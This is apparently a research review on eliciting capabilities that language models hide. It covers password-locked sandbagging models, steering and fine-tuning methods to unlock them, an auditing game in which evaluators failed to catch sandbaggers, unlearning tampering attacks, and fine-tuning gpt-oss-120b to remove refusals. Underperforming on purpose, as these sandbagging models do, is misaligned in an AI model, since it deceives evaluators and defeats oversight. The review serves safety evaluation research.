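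The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Llama 7B, a mediocre model, often produced wrong solutions. Training the locked model on Llama 7B's solutions made it better than Llama 7B but often left it far below its true ability, however many solutions were used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which tested for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning the model on answers from an earlier Claude.

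Reinforcement learning needs a way to mark the model's own attempts, but no worked solutions. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 answers in each round, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64. After 50 rounds, this had recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining bugs. It worked much less well for mathematics, because the locked model had learned to imitate a weak model that almost never solved the problems, and so produced too few correct answers to reward. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that researchers can also train some models to resist elicitation by reinforcement learning, although fine-tuning on worked examples quickly restored their abilities.

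### Activation steering and the dispute over it

Each layer of a language model passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model runs, without changing its weights. Researchers typically record the activations in two situations, for example when the model answers correctly and when it gives wrong answers on purpose. They average the activations in each situation and subtract one average from the other to get a direction. They then push the activations along this direction while the model answers new questions, to try to make it answer correctly. This takes less compute than fine-tuning and can also help locate the part of the model that hides the capability.

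*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with other methods on locked models. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), that study found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities but steering could not, and that only fine-tuning worked for writing code. *The Elicitation Game* recommended fine-tuning.

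Le and colleagues dispute the verdict on steering. They argue that earlier attempts failed largely because they pushed the activations by a fixed amount. Le and colleagues instead move them to the exact position they occupy when the model answers properly. If h is the activation, v is the direction (with length one) and t\* is the position in the recordings of proper answers, the change is

h → h − (h·v)v + t\*v

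The subtraction removes h's component along the direction, and the last term replaces it with the value from the recordings. Le and colleagues call this reference-grafting.

The exact position along the direction matters because the capability unlocks abruptly. In one small model, the locked state was at −28 and the unlocked state at +68. Accuracy stayed low until roughly +31, about 61% of the way across, and then jumped. Setting the position to zero, a common form of steering, gets only 29% of the way across. On average, this recovered about a third of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores.

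On multiple-choice science questions, grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the gap in all eleven locked models that Le and colleagues built, about as much as fine-tuning did. On password-locked models that Hofstätter's team had released, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. On coding tasks, it recovered at least 92% in three specialised coding models but only 39% in a general-purpose one, and it made that model's code worse even when the password was supplied. The coding results come from Le and colleagues' own locks, so they do not directly overturn the earlier finding.

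These figures have a serious limitation, because the recordings of proper answers came from the locked model with the password supplied. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an evaluator who knows the password doesn't need an elicitation method. When Le and colleagues tested grafting on hazardous knowledge without the password, it recovered only about 28% of the gap. This is a fairer estimate of how grafting would perform in a real evaluation, and it is much worse than what Greenblatt and colleagues achieved with a single good example and no password.

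An evaluator would also have to know what made the model underperform. A direction recorded from a model password-locked on school science questions worked well on a model locked on hazardous biology, so the subject hardly mattered. But a direction recorded from a model that was following an instruction to fail recovered none of the hidden capability in a model locked by fine-tuning.

*The Elicitation Game* also included a harder lock that adds circuit-breaking, which trains the model's activations, as well as its answers, to change when the password is missing. Grafting recovered none of the ability from the version that Le and colleagues built, and their fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. Removing the circuit-breaking weights brought back the ordinary lock, so the ability was still there. In Hofstätter's own circuit-broken model, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the ability when the researchers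 looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. But much of its text was incoherent, and counting only coherent answers reduced the figure to 35%.

### Auditing games for sandbagging

In all these experiments the researchers knew that the model was hiding something. AISI, working with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether evaluators could detect this without being told. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and chose the tests. The blue team received the models and their scores and had to decide which models were sandbagging. It could compare them with a small model that it knew to be harmless.

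The red team made two sandbagging models, both from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. "Cedar" imitated an 8-billion-parameter Llama on many tests unless a password was present. "Oak" underperformed only on hacking exercises, and its password was two-space indentation, instead of the usual four, in the description of its tools. The red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits to distract the blue team.

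The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. It then had another 80 hours when it could also fine-tune the models. To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbaggers and at 50% or less for the other three models.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
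| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, which is worse than coin tosses would do on average. After the first phase, it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar's mistakes looked natural because it had learned them from a model that really made them. The blue team became suspicious of Yew because it performed like a small model and the team thought it was a large one.

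The blue team got a better clue from activations. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise the activations of a model that was pretending to be dishonest. The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, but they also responded to Baobab's double negatives, and the blue team did not rely on them.

Fine-tuning was the most useful method. Training Cedar on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a task restored its full ability on that task. The blue team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking exercises. It trained Oak on other tasks instead, saw no improvement in its hacking, and lowered its estimate. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one hacking example, and its score rose by about 35 points. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that unlocking spreads between subjects, but a narrow lock can prevent this, as it did in Oak. An evaluator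 who trains a model only on harmless tasks, hoping to unlock the dangerous ability too, could miss such a lock.

A higher score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging, because fine-tuning also improves models that aren't sandbagging. Training on one example raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, and the known harmless model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems. Most of the models became almost perfect at noughts and crosses after training on one game, because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves.

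Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune models on the tests to remove any sandbagging, without first checking whether there is any. This makes sense for finding out how dangerous a model could be, but it is less satisfactory if the developer also needs to know whether the model was deceiving its testers, since deception would be a reason to distrust it in other ways.

The game is too small to provide the detection rate that Bova and colleagues' statistical model needs. There was only one blue team, and it had done better in an easier practice game, where it caught one of two sandbaggers and made no false accusations. The game does show that a determined developer could make a sandbagging model that competent evaluators would approve after 160 hours of work.

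### Knowledge suppressed by unlearning

Unlearning is meant to make a model forget specific knowledge, such as hazardous biology, while keeping everything else it knows. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well it works. They applied eight unlearning methods to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and saved eight checkpoints from each during training. Adding one model published by another team brought the total to 65. They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

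The original model answered 70% of the questions correctly. After unlearning, the best version from each method answered 24% to 32% correctly (guessing would give 25%). Che and colleagues then tried eleven ways to recover the knowledge. Five changed only the prompt, and the best of these raised the scores to between 27% and 39%. An evaluator who could only write prompts might reasonably have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone.

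The other six attacks tampered with the model's activations or weights and recovered far more. Fine-tuning for at most 16 steps (adjustments of the weights) on at most 128 examples restored over 30 percentage points for every unlearning method that had left the model useful. A single step restored over 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. One unlearning method was much more resistant, with a score of only 36% after the strongest attack, but it had ruined the model, which scored 0.12 out of 1 on a test of conversation, compared with 0.78 for the original.

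These results also cast doubt on how well circuit-broken locks resist fine-tuning. The unlearning method that best removed the target knowledge without harming the rest was a form of circuit-breaking, and tampering raised the model's score from 26% to 66%. Le and colleagues may have failed to remove such a lock by fine-tuning because of how they trained the model, rather than because the lock is especially durable.

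Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering could reveal how a model would respond to prompts that evaluators hadn't thought of. This would help with closed models, whose users can't change the weights. For each of the 65 models, they compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks with the best of the five prompting attacks. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much capability in 64 cases. They then repeated the comparison with a private attack from AISI, which most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well in 60.

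Fine-tuning therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve, which is what Clymer's argument for a "bounding adversary" requires. This is not a guaranteed upper bound, since the private attack did better on five models. The 92% success rate also may not hold for new models, because all 65 came from the same original model and many were snapshots of the same training run.

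Three underlying factors also accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the eleven attacks worked, which suggests that the attacks exploit related weaknesses. This helps an evaluator who can't try everything, but it doesn't protect against an attack that works in a completely different way.

### Revealing knowledge or teaching it

If a model answers biology questions after someone trains it on biology, the training may have uncovered old knowledge or supplied new knowledge. Fast recovery suggests that the knowledge was still there, but Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that speed alone can't show which happened. Nobody knows how many steps the model would have needed if it had lost the knowledge, and some unlearning methods are designed simply to slow fine-tuning.

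Deeb and Roger begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose that it had been founded in 1949 instead, and that the model had learned that date and then unlearned it. If unlearning works, the final weights should be no different, apart from the randomness of training. Formally, let Y be the true answer, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if and only if

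I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells you about another.

Researchers can't directly calculate how much information remains in a real model's weights after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger estimate it using facts that can't be guessed from one another. For example, knowing when one event took place is almost no help in guessing when an unrelated event took place. They make the model unlearn five groups of such facts, retrain it on four of them and test it on the fifth. If the model now gets the fifth group right, the answers must have been in the weights before retraining.

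When the facts came from the model's original training, this procedure recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the model would have had without unlearning, for all three unlearning methods tested. Most of the knowledge had been hidden rather than removed, so much of what Che and colleagues recovered had probably been hidden too.

Deeb and Roger used the birthdays of made-up people to check that retraining itself taught a model nothing useful. A model trained on four groups of birthdays got at most 31% right in a fifth group it had never seen, compared with about 25% for guessing. In a harder check, they hid individual birthdays while preserving others of the same kind. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

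Unlearning seemed to work better when Deeb and Roger first taught a model the made-up birthdays by fine-tuning and then tried to remove them. For two of the three unlearning methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy. They suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge only superficially, which makes it easier to erase than knowledge from pre-training. If so, researchers who test an unlearning method on facts they added by fine-tuning will overestimate how well it removes knowledge from pre-training.

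This control is the best available for facts, but it doesn't work for skills. Nobody can divide programming into unrelated parts, because learning half of it makes someone better at the other half. A negative result would also be inconclusive, since a model might hide each fact in a separate way.

When a skill is password-locked, researchers can use the password to check how much of a gain comes from unlocking it. Oak improved by about 35 points after one hacking example, but the password raised its score by only 13, so at least 22 points came from something else. The example may have taught Oak something, or brought out an ability that the password did not. Researchers can also compare the gain with that of a model trained the same way without a lock, which matters because the harmless models gained 10 points.

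Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned their locked model on bad answers from the weak model it had learned to imitate. This training should not have taught it anything, but its scores rose slightly on two of the four main tasks. Good answers produced much larger gains, so this effect explains only a small part of the unlocking.

### Knowledge the model never learned

The clearest comparison would be with a model that never had the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several such models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, after removing documents containing terms associated with hazardous biology. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The resulting models did no better than chance on a version of WMDP-Bio that left out the answer options, while their general knowledge appeared unaffected.

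O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology text. They report that the filtered models substantially resisted relearning it throughout. Safeguards that developers add after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Even harmless fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid the circuit-breaking safeguards they tested for comparison, but it did not affect the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology.

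The 10,000-step run took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $136 at $4 per chip-hour, the price assumed earlier for retraining Llama. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands, but they expect good data to be a bigger obstacle. The WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to make, and an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars, and find expert help, to assemble suitable data. Most of the cost of unlocking would then be for data and expertise rather than computing.

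Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a search tool could supply some of the knowledge a model lacks. This may not help an attacker much, because a person who can find the right document can also read it, but a more capable model might combine or explain documents that the person could not understand. None of the safeguards in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

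O'Brien and colleagues think that filtering training data works for precise facts but not for tendencies such as rudeness. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into producing it. A model can be offensive without special knowledge, but it is unlikely to guess the results of an obscure experiment. Much larger models might work out some of the missing facts from the rest of what they know, so it is unclear how well filtering would work for them.

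### Unlocking costs compared

The table puts the three states side by side. The studies used different models and tests, so only the large differences mean much.

| State of the ability | Study | Examples used | Amount of training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Greenblatt and colleagues | 1 for long answers; a few hundred for multiple choice | Many passes over the examples | Most of the hidden performance recovered |
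| Locked | Taylor and colleagues | 1 | Many passes over the example | All of the hidden performance recovered |
| Unlearned | Che and colleagues | Up to 128 | Up to 16 steps | Over 30 points recovered for every method that left the model useful |
| Unlearned | Deeb and Roger | 628 questions | Up to 6 passes | At least 88% of accuracy recovered on other facts |
| Never learned | O'Brien and colleagues | 24,453 documents | Up to 10,000 steps (2 passes) | Substantial resistance |

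Unlearning seems to make knowledge only a little harder to recover, since the knowledge came back with about as many examples as some of the password locks required. Filtering makes it much harder to recover, as the filtered models withstood about 600 times as many steps as it took to undo unlearning.

Even so, 305 million tokens is about 0.06% of the 550 billion on which O'Brien and colleagues trained each model. If ten times as much fine-tuning would give a model the missing knowledge, an attacker would still need less than 1% of the original number of training tokens. Hazardous biology would then count as a latent capability even though the model had never learned any. As with Llama, whether fine-tuning reveals or teaches an ability hardly matters to someone assessing an open release, but it matters to a developer who wants to know if unlearning worked or if a model was sandbagging.

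### How closely built locks resemble natural concealment

A password-locked model is a good imitation of what a dishonest developer might build to hide a capability. Greenblatt and colleagues compare such a developer to Volkswagen, which concealed its cars' high emissions from regulators. A company that wanted to deceive AI evaluators could train a model much as the red team trained Cedar.

A password-locked model is an imperfect stand-in for one that starts to underperform without being trained to. Greenblatt and colleagues list several reasons why underperformance that arises naturally might be harder to undo. Their locks follow a simple rule, while natural concealment could depend on the context in complicated ways. They also trained their models to do the hidden task especially well, which probably made the ability easier to elicit.

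One experiment tested part of this worry by training very small models with the lock in place from the beginning, instead of adding it to a finished model. These models took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked after training. That was still a small number, but the task was a toy one involving short strings of digits, so the result is weak evidence of how a large model might hide something it learned in pre-training.

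Le and colleagues tested a case somewhat closer to natural sandbagging. They used reinforcement learning to reward a model for wrong answers whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation, without giving it a fixed password or showing it which wrong answers to choose. Grafting recovered 95% to 101% of the gap in three model families. But when they trained a model to write out its answers freely, in three of four runs no graft worked while keeping the text fluent.

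Real sandbagging might also be easier to catch. Cedar and Oak had learned when to fail without reasoning about it. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model without such training might have to work out when to underperform, and how to do so plausibly, in text that evaluators can read. But a model capable of that reasoning might also perform well whenever it thinks it is being trained and go back to failing afterwards.

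*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that a method's success on an easy lock may only show that the lock was weak. Failures are therefore more informative than successes. If prompting can't expose Cedar, evaluators have good reason not to rely on prompting for a model that might have a hidden capability, while fine-tuning's success on Cedar is a much weaker reason to rely on fine-tuning. Harder locks would provide a better test, but researchers must also be able to show that the ability is still there, or they may search for one that the lock has destroyed.

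The locked-model experiments also had a source of correct answers, usually a stronger model or an answer key. Barnett and Thiergart raised the problem of tasks for which nobody has such answers. On those tasks, evaluators would have to rely on reinforcement learning, which was less dependable on the locked models.

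## Fine-tuning a real model for the worst case

Researchers who lock a model themselves know what it can do without the lock. A company about to publish a new model's weights doesn't have that knowledge, but it can fine-tune the model to be as dangerous as possible, as an attacker might, and see how far it gets. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

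Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the finished model refused harmful requests, which is weak evidence because anyone can train the model to stop refusing.

### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with skilled engineers, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the means to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch, but could give it a lot of further training. OpenAI simulated this attacker with the training system it uses for its own reasoning models. Few real attackers would have a system as good, so OpenAI was a strong "bounding adversary" in Clymer's sense.

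OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the model's original training run at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $8.4 million at the $4 per chip-hour assumed earlier. An attacker with a budget near the top of the seven-figure range could therefore buy as much computing as OpenAI used for that run. The main obstacles to building a rival model would be expertise, data and the cost of failed experiments.

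The study therefore estimates the capability the model can reach with one generous budget. It gives no cost for unlocking dangerous capability because the model never reached the danger threshold. OpenAI left cost estimates for attackers with fewer resources to later work.

The team wanted to stop the model from refusing and to make it better at biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, also covers AI systems that could speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues left out this category because gpt-oss-120b was far from the threshold and a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to get it there.

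The threshold that mattered for the release was "High", which in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology in July 2025, so the worry that an open-weight model might reach the same level was realistic.

For comparison, the team tested o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High in both fields. In biology, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to represent what people could already get from a closed model by evading its safeguards. They also tested three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

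### Biology

A further round of reinforcement learning was enough to bring the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0%, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. The team then trained it to search the web and to answer specialist biology questions. Some of the training targeted finding mistakes in laboratory protocols (the step-by-step instructions for an experiment), the task on which early versions trailed human experts most.

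The table compares the fine-tuned model with human experts on the four main tests.

| Test | Task | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Write answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Tacit knowledge | Choose answers about know-how that specialists rarely write down | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
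| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a published protocol | 42% (median); 54% (a stricter standard) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the mistake in an unpublished protocol | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the experts |

The long-form questions are the clearest case of a latent capability. The released model scored 0% because it refused every question, but the fine-tuned version beat the experts, so the 0% was a severe underestimate of what the model could do.

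Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing the model's refusals and letting it use a browser. An attacker with much less than a seven-figure budget could probably get a good part of the same gain, because people had already published many open-weight models with the refusals removed, and the released gpt-oss-120b could already use a browser.

Debugging protocols was harder, and on ProtocolQA every model scored below OpenAI's baseline, the median score of 19 scientists with PhDs. But a model might do well on this test because it had seen the protocols during training. After outside reviewers raised concerns about the test's reliability, OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench, for which scientists wrote out protocols that they had used themselves and that were not available online. Twelve experts then answered one question on each of 52 protocols. The fine-tuned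 model and the original gpt-oss-120b both did significantly better on this test than the three open-weight rivals, but no model reached the 80th-percentile expert score.

The fine-tuned model also scored below o3 on most tests. Wallace and colleagues found it one point ahead of o3 on tacit knowledge, but OpenAI's model card lists o3 first on that test too. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, while the model card gives results for the released version, which may explain the difference. On four further tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

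The team also gave the model more computing time on the tacit-knowledge test. They had several copies answer each question independently and took the most common answer, but the score didn't rise.

Removing some biology from the original training data made no visible difference either. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss-120b's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. After both were trained in the same way to stop refusing requests, they did about equally well in biology. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, lost most of their knowledge of the subject, so the details of the filtering probably matter a lot.

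Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker may therefore gain little by training gpt-oss-120b on more biology text. They did not try such training, though, and they list this omission as one reason they might have underestimated the model, since many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the team used "capture the flag" challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a system or decodes a file to find a hidden piece of text. They trained the model on 264 challenges, mostly at high school and university level, and kept the professional ones for the final test. The model could browse the web, but the team blocked sites that contained solutions. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded in any of 12 attempts.

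The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI reports that the fine-tuned model scored three points below o3.

The team also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must carry out several steps in sequence. Every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues report some successes with hints, while the model card reports none. The team had no human baseline but expected a security professional could solve all five ranges and most of the challenges.

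A score of 0% before and after training is hard to interpret, because the model might have improved a lot and still failed at the last step. OpenAI ran 30 attempts per test. A model that fails all 30 could still have a true success rate of about 10%, according to the statistical rule of three.

Wallace and colleagues tried other ways to raise the scores on the challenges. They trained the model on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3, and they had it propose several possible actions at each step and choose the best. None of these methods added more than four points. (They treated hundreds of repeated attempts separately, as a forecast.)

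They attribute the small gain partly to the fact that the two changes that had helped most in biology, removing refusals and adding browsing, did little in cybersecurity. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something helpful only 4% of the time.

That left skill, and OpenAI had already done most of the training for it. Before release, gpt-oss-120b had gone through extensive reinforcement learning on coding and other agentic tasks. Most of its remaining failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling its tools, or giving up on a promising approach too soon. A few hundred hacking challenges were unlikely to fix these habits if the much larger training run had not. METR had a similar experience with GPT-4.

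This is plausible, but some of these failures look fixable with a better scaffold. A program that tracks the time limit and reminds the agent of approaches it has dropped would address at least two of them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple and that other researchers have done better with scaffolds that divide the work among several agents. Their training data also covered cryptography well but included no newly discovered flaws in real software. The small gain could mean that the model had little further capability to elicit, or that it had more and the elicitation was too weak to bring it out. The transcripts favour the first explanation but don't rule out the second.

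The outside reviewers METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations on an early draft. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. It did not adopt an urgent recommendation to use a stronger scaffold in all the tests. OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little more from doing it everywhere.

### From test scores to a release

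OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after fine-tuning. OpenAI also concluded that releasing the model would not significantly advance what people could do in biology with open-weight models. The first conclusion is about absolute risk, or how dangerous the model is in itself, while the second is about marginal risk, or how much danger the release adds to what is already available.

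For biology, the case on absolute risk depends heavily on the debugging tests. The fine-tuned model beat the experts on the long-form questions, and OpenAI reports that every model it tested beat the human average of 40% on a set of virology problems. The fine-tuned model's weakness at debugging protocols was the main evidence that it would not help a novice enough to count as High. This inference works only if a novice needs that help and cannot get it elsewhere. One reviewer recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap. That seems right, but it also shows how heavily the assessment relied on a harmless proxy task.

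Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model, so they compared gpt-oss-120b at its most dangerous with rivals more or less as released. This makes the evidence on marginal risk stronger in one respect, because fine-tuning the rivals could only have raised their best scores and made gpt-oss-120b look like less of an advance. But the study did not measure how dangerous Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking could become. If either would have passed the High threshold after the same fine-tuning, OpenAI's comparison would have missed it.

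Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. The larger gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-120b, fits on a single chip with 80 GB of memory. If a rival model with the same score needs a whole server, releasing gpt-oss-120b gives more people that capability even though the best available score stays the same. Wallace and colleagues note that they did not measure ease of fine-tuning and use.

An estimate of marginal risk also depends on when it is made. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss-120b mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the work, and OpenAI found that they were competitive with its fine-tuned model in biology. The marginal risk of the same model would have seemed higher a few weeks earlier. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that the gain from fine-tuning also grows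 with the strength of the model that an attacker can learn from, so a worst-case estimate can become too low as stronger models appear.

A more serious problem is that small increases add up. Suppose the danger threshold on some test is 60%, the best open-weight model scores 40%, and developers consider a release acceptable if it adds less than five points. Five successive releases that each add four points would all be acceptable, but together they would reach the threshold. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

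Relying on marginal risk also lets the least careful developer set the standard for the rest. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that one company can do minimal testing and freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. The more careful company can then argue, perhaps correctly, that its own model adds little risk, but this reasoning gives no developer a reason to stop releasing models.

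Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company could not intervene after publishing the weights. This is an odd reason, since a developer that can't correct a mistake has more cause to worry about how dangerous the model is in itself. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) draw that lesson in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They use marginal risk to decide how much testing a release needs, but also ask developers to review periodically whether the accumulated progress of open-weight models calls for a stricter threshold.

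### How the gap changes with model size

OpenAI fine-tuned only the larger of its two models, on the assumption that it was the more dangerous one. A study from the previous month supports this. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published software that removes a model's safeguards and measures the difference. They used it on Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights, and on a second family, Qwen 2.5. (The largest Llama was too big for the software, so they fine-tuned it separately.)

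They estimate a model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying the share of dangerous requests it complies with by its accuracy on WMDP, the public multiple-choice test that Che and colleagues used in their unlearning experiments. The safety gap is the increase in this product when the safeguards are removed.

Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests. Without safeguards, the models complied with up to 95%. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the safeguards affected only the models' willingness to answer. Accuracy rose with model size, however, from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. If both complied with 95% of requests, their effective dangerous capability would be about 0.52 and 0.81. Most of the original models stayed below 0.05, whatever their size.

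These figures probably understate how fast the gap grows, because guessing alone would score 25%. With guesses removed, the smallest model knew about 40% of the answers and the largest about 80%, so the gap would double rather than grow by just over half.

The flat scores of the original models matter most for release decisions. The larger models had learned more hazardous biology, but their refusals hid almost all of it. A developer who tested each new model with its safeguards on would have seen low, steady scores while the models' dangerous capabilities increased.

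The attacker's fine-tuning lowered the quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, though the loss was smaller in larger models. A second method, which edits the weights without any training, caused almost no loss.

The toolkit removes refusals but, unlike OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning, does not try to make a model better at biology or hacking, so it gives a lower estimate of the worst case. Dombrowski and colleagues caution that compliance multiplied by accuracy is a rough proxy. A model might know the harmless facts in WMDP and still give poor answers to dangerous requests. Two model families are too few to show that the gap always grows with size.

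### Whether other developers have followed

Outsiders would struggle to repeat the gpt-oss study. OpenAI described the training only in outline and, reasonably, did not release the fine-tuned models, because they would help attackers. Other teams can still fine-tune the public weights with their own methods. But few of them have comparable training systems, so a weaker result would not show that OpenAI had overestimated the risk.

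In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemma 3. Only OpenAI reported any tests of what happens when someone tampers with the model. The other developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

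Casper and colleagues also consider fine-tuning alone too narrow a test. An attacker can alter a model in many other ways, and a safeguard that withstands one may fail against another. Testing every combination would take too many resources, and nobody yet knows which ones an evaluator can safely skip. They warn that without a common standard, developers may be tempted to add superficial safeguards that do well on whichever tests the developers choose to run. *TamperBench*, a benchmark from FAR.AI, is a step towards such a standard and compares 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering.

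Public information about releases in 2026 is patchy, but the clearest example of a worst-case test is in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report for a family of open models from Switzerland. The developers tested each release candidate alongside a version with its refusals removed, to show what the model would do for someone who had stripped them out. They ran both versions through every scenario that involved a malicious user, in five languages, including Serbian, which has less training data. The procedure does not include training the model to become more dangerous, which was the more expensive half of OpenAI's study. The developers also gave early access to a security company and two Swiss government laboratories.

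Tse and colleagues say that worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning are necessary before an open-weight release. Z.AI, which helped write that recommendation, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Selected security partners tested it first, broader access followed, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The framework's account of the release does not mention adversarial fine-tuning as one of those evaluations. A staged release gives the developer time to change its mind, but the developer still needs to test what an attacker could do with the weights.

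Governments sometimes do the testing. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and appeared four days before the deadline for publishing the model's weights. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, reported no fine-tuning. The safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive operations, so there was little need for fine-tuning to get past them.

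One of their tests was a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because nobody was defending it. A year earlier, no model in OpenAI's study had completed any of its ranges unaided, but those ranges were different, so the results are not directly comparable.

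Kimi K3's marginal risk depends on which models it is compared with. It looks unremarkable beside the best American closed models, which reached step 28.5 on average. But an attacker who needs a model that nobody can monitor or switch off has to use an open-weight one. The strongest open-weight model for cybersecurity a month earlier, GLM-5.2, had reached only step 11, so for that attacker Kimi K3 was a large advance.

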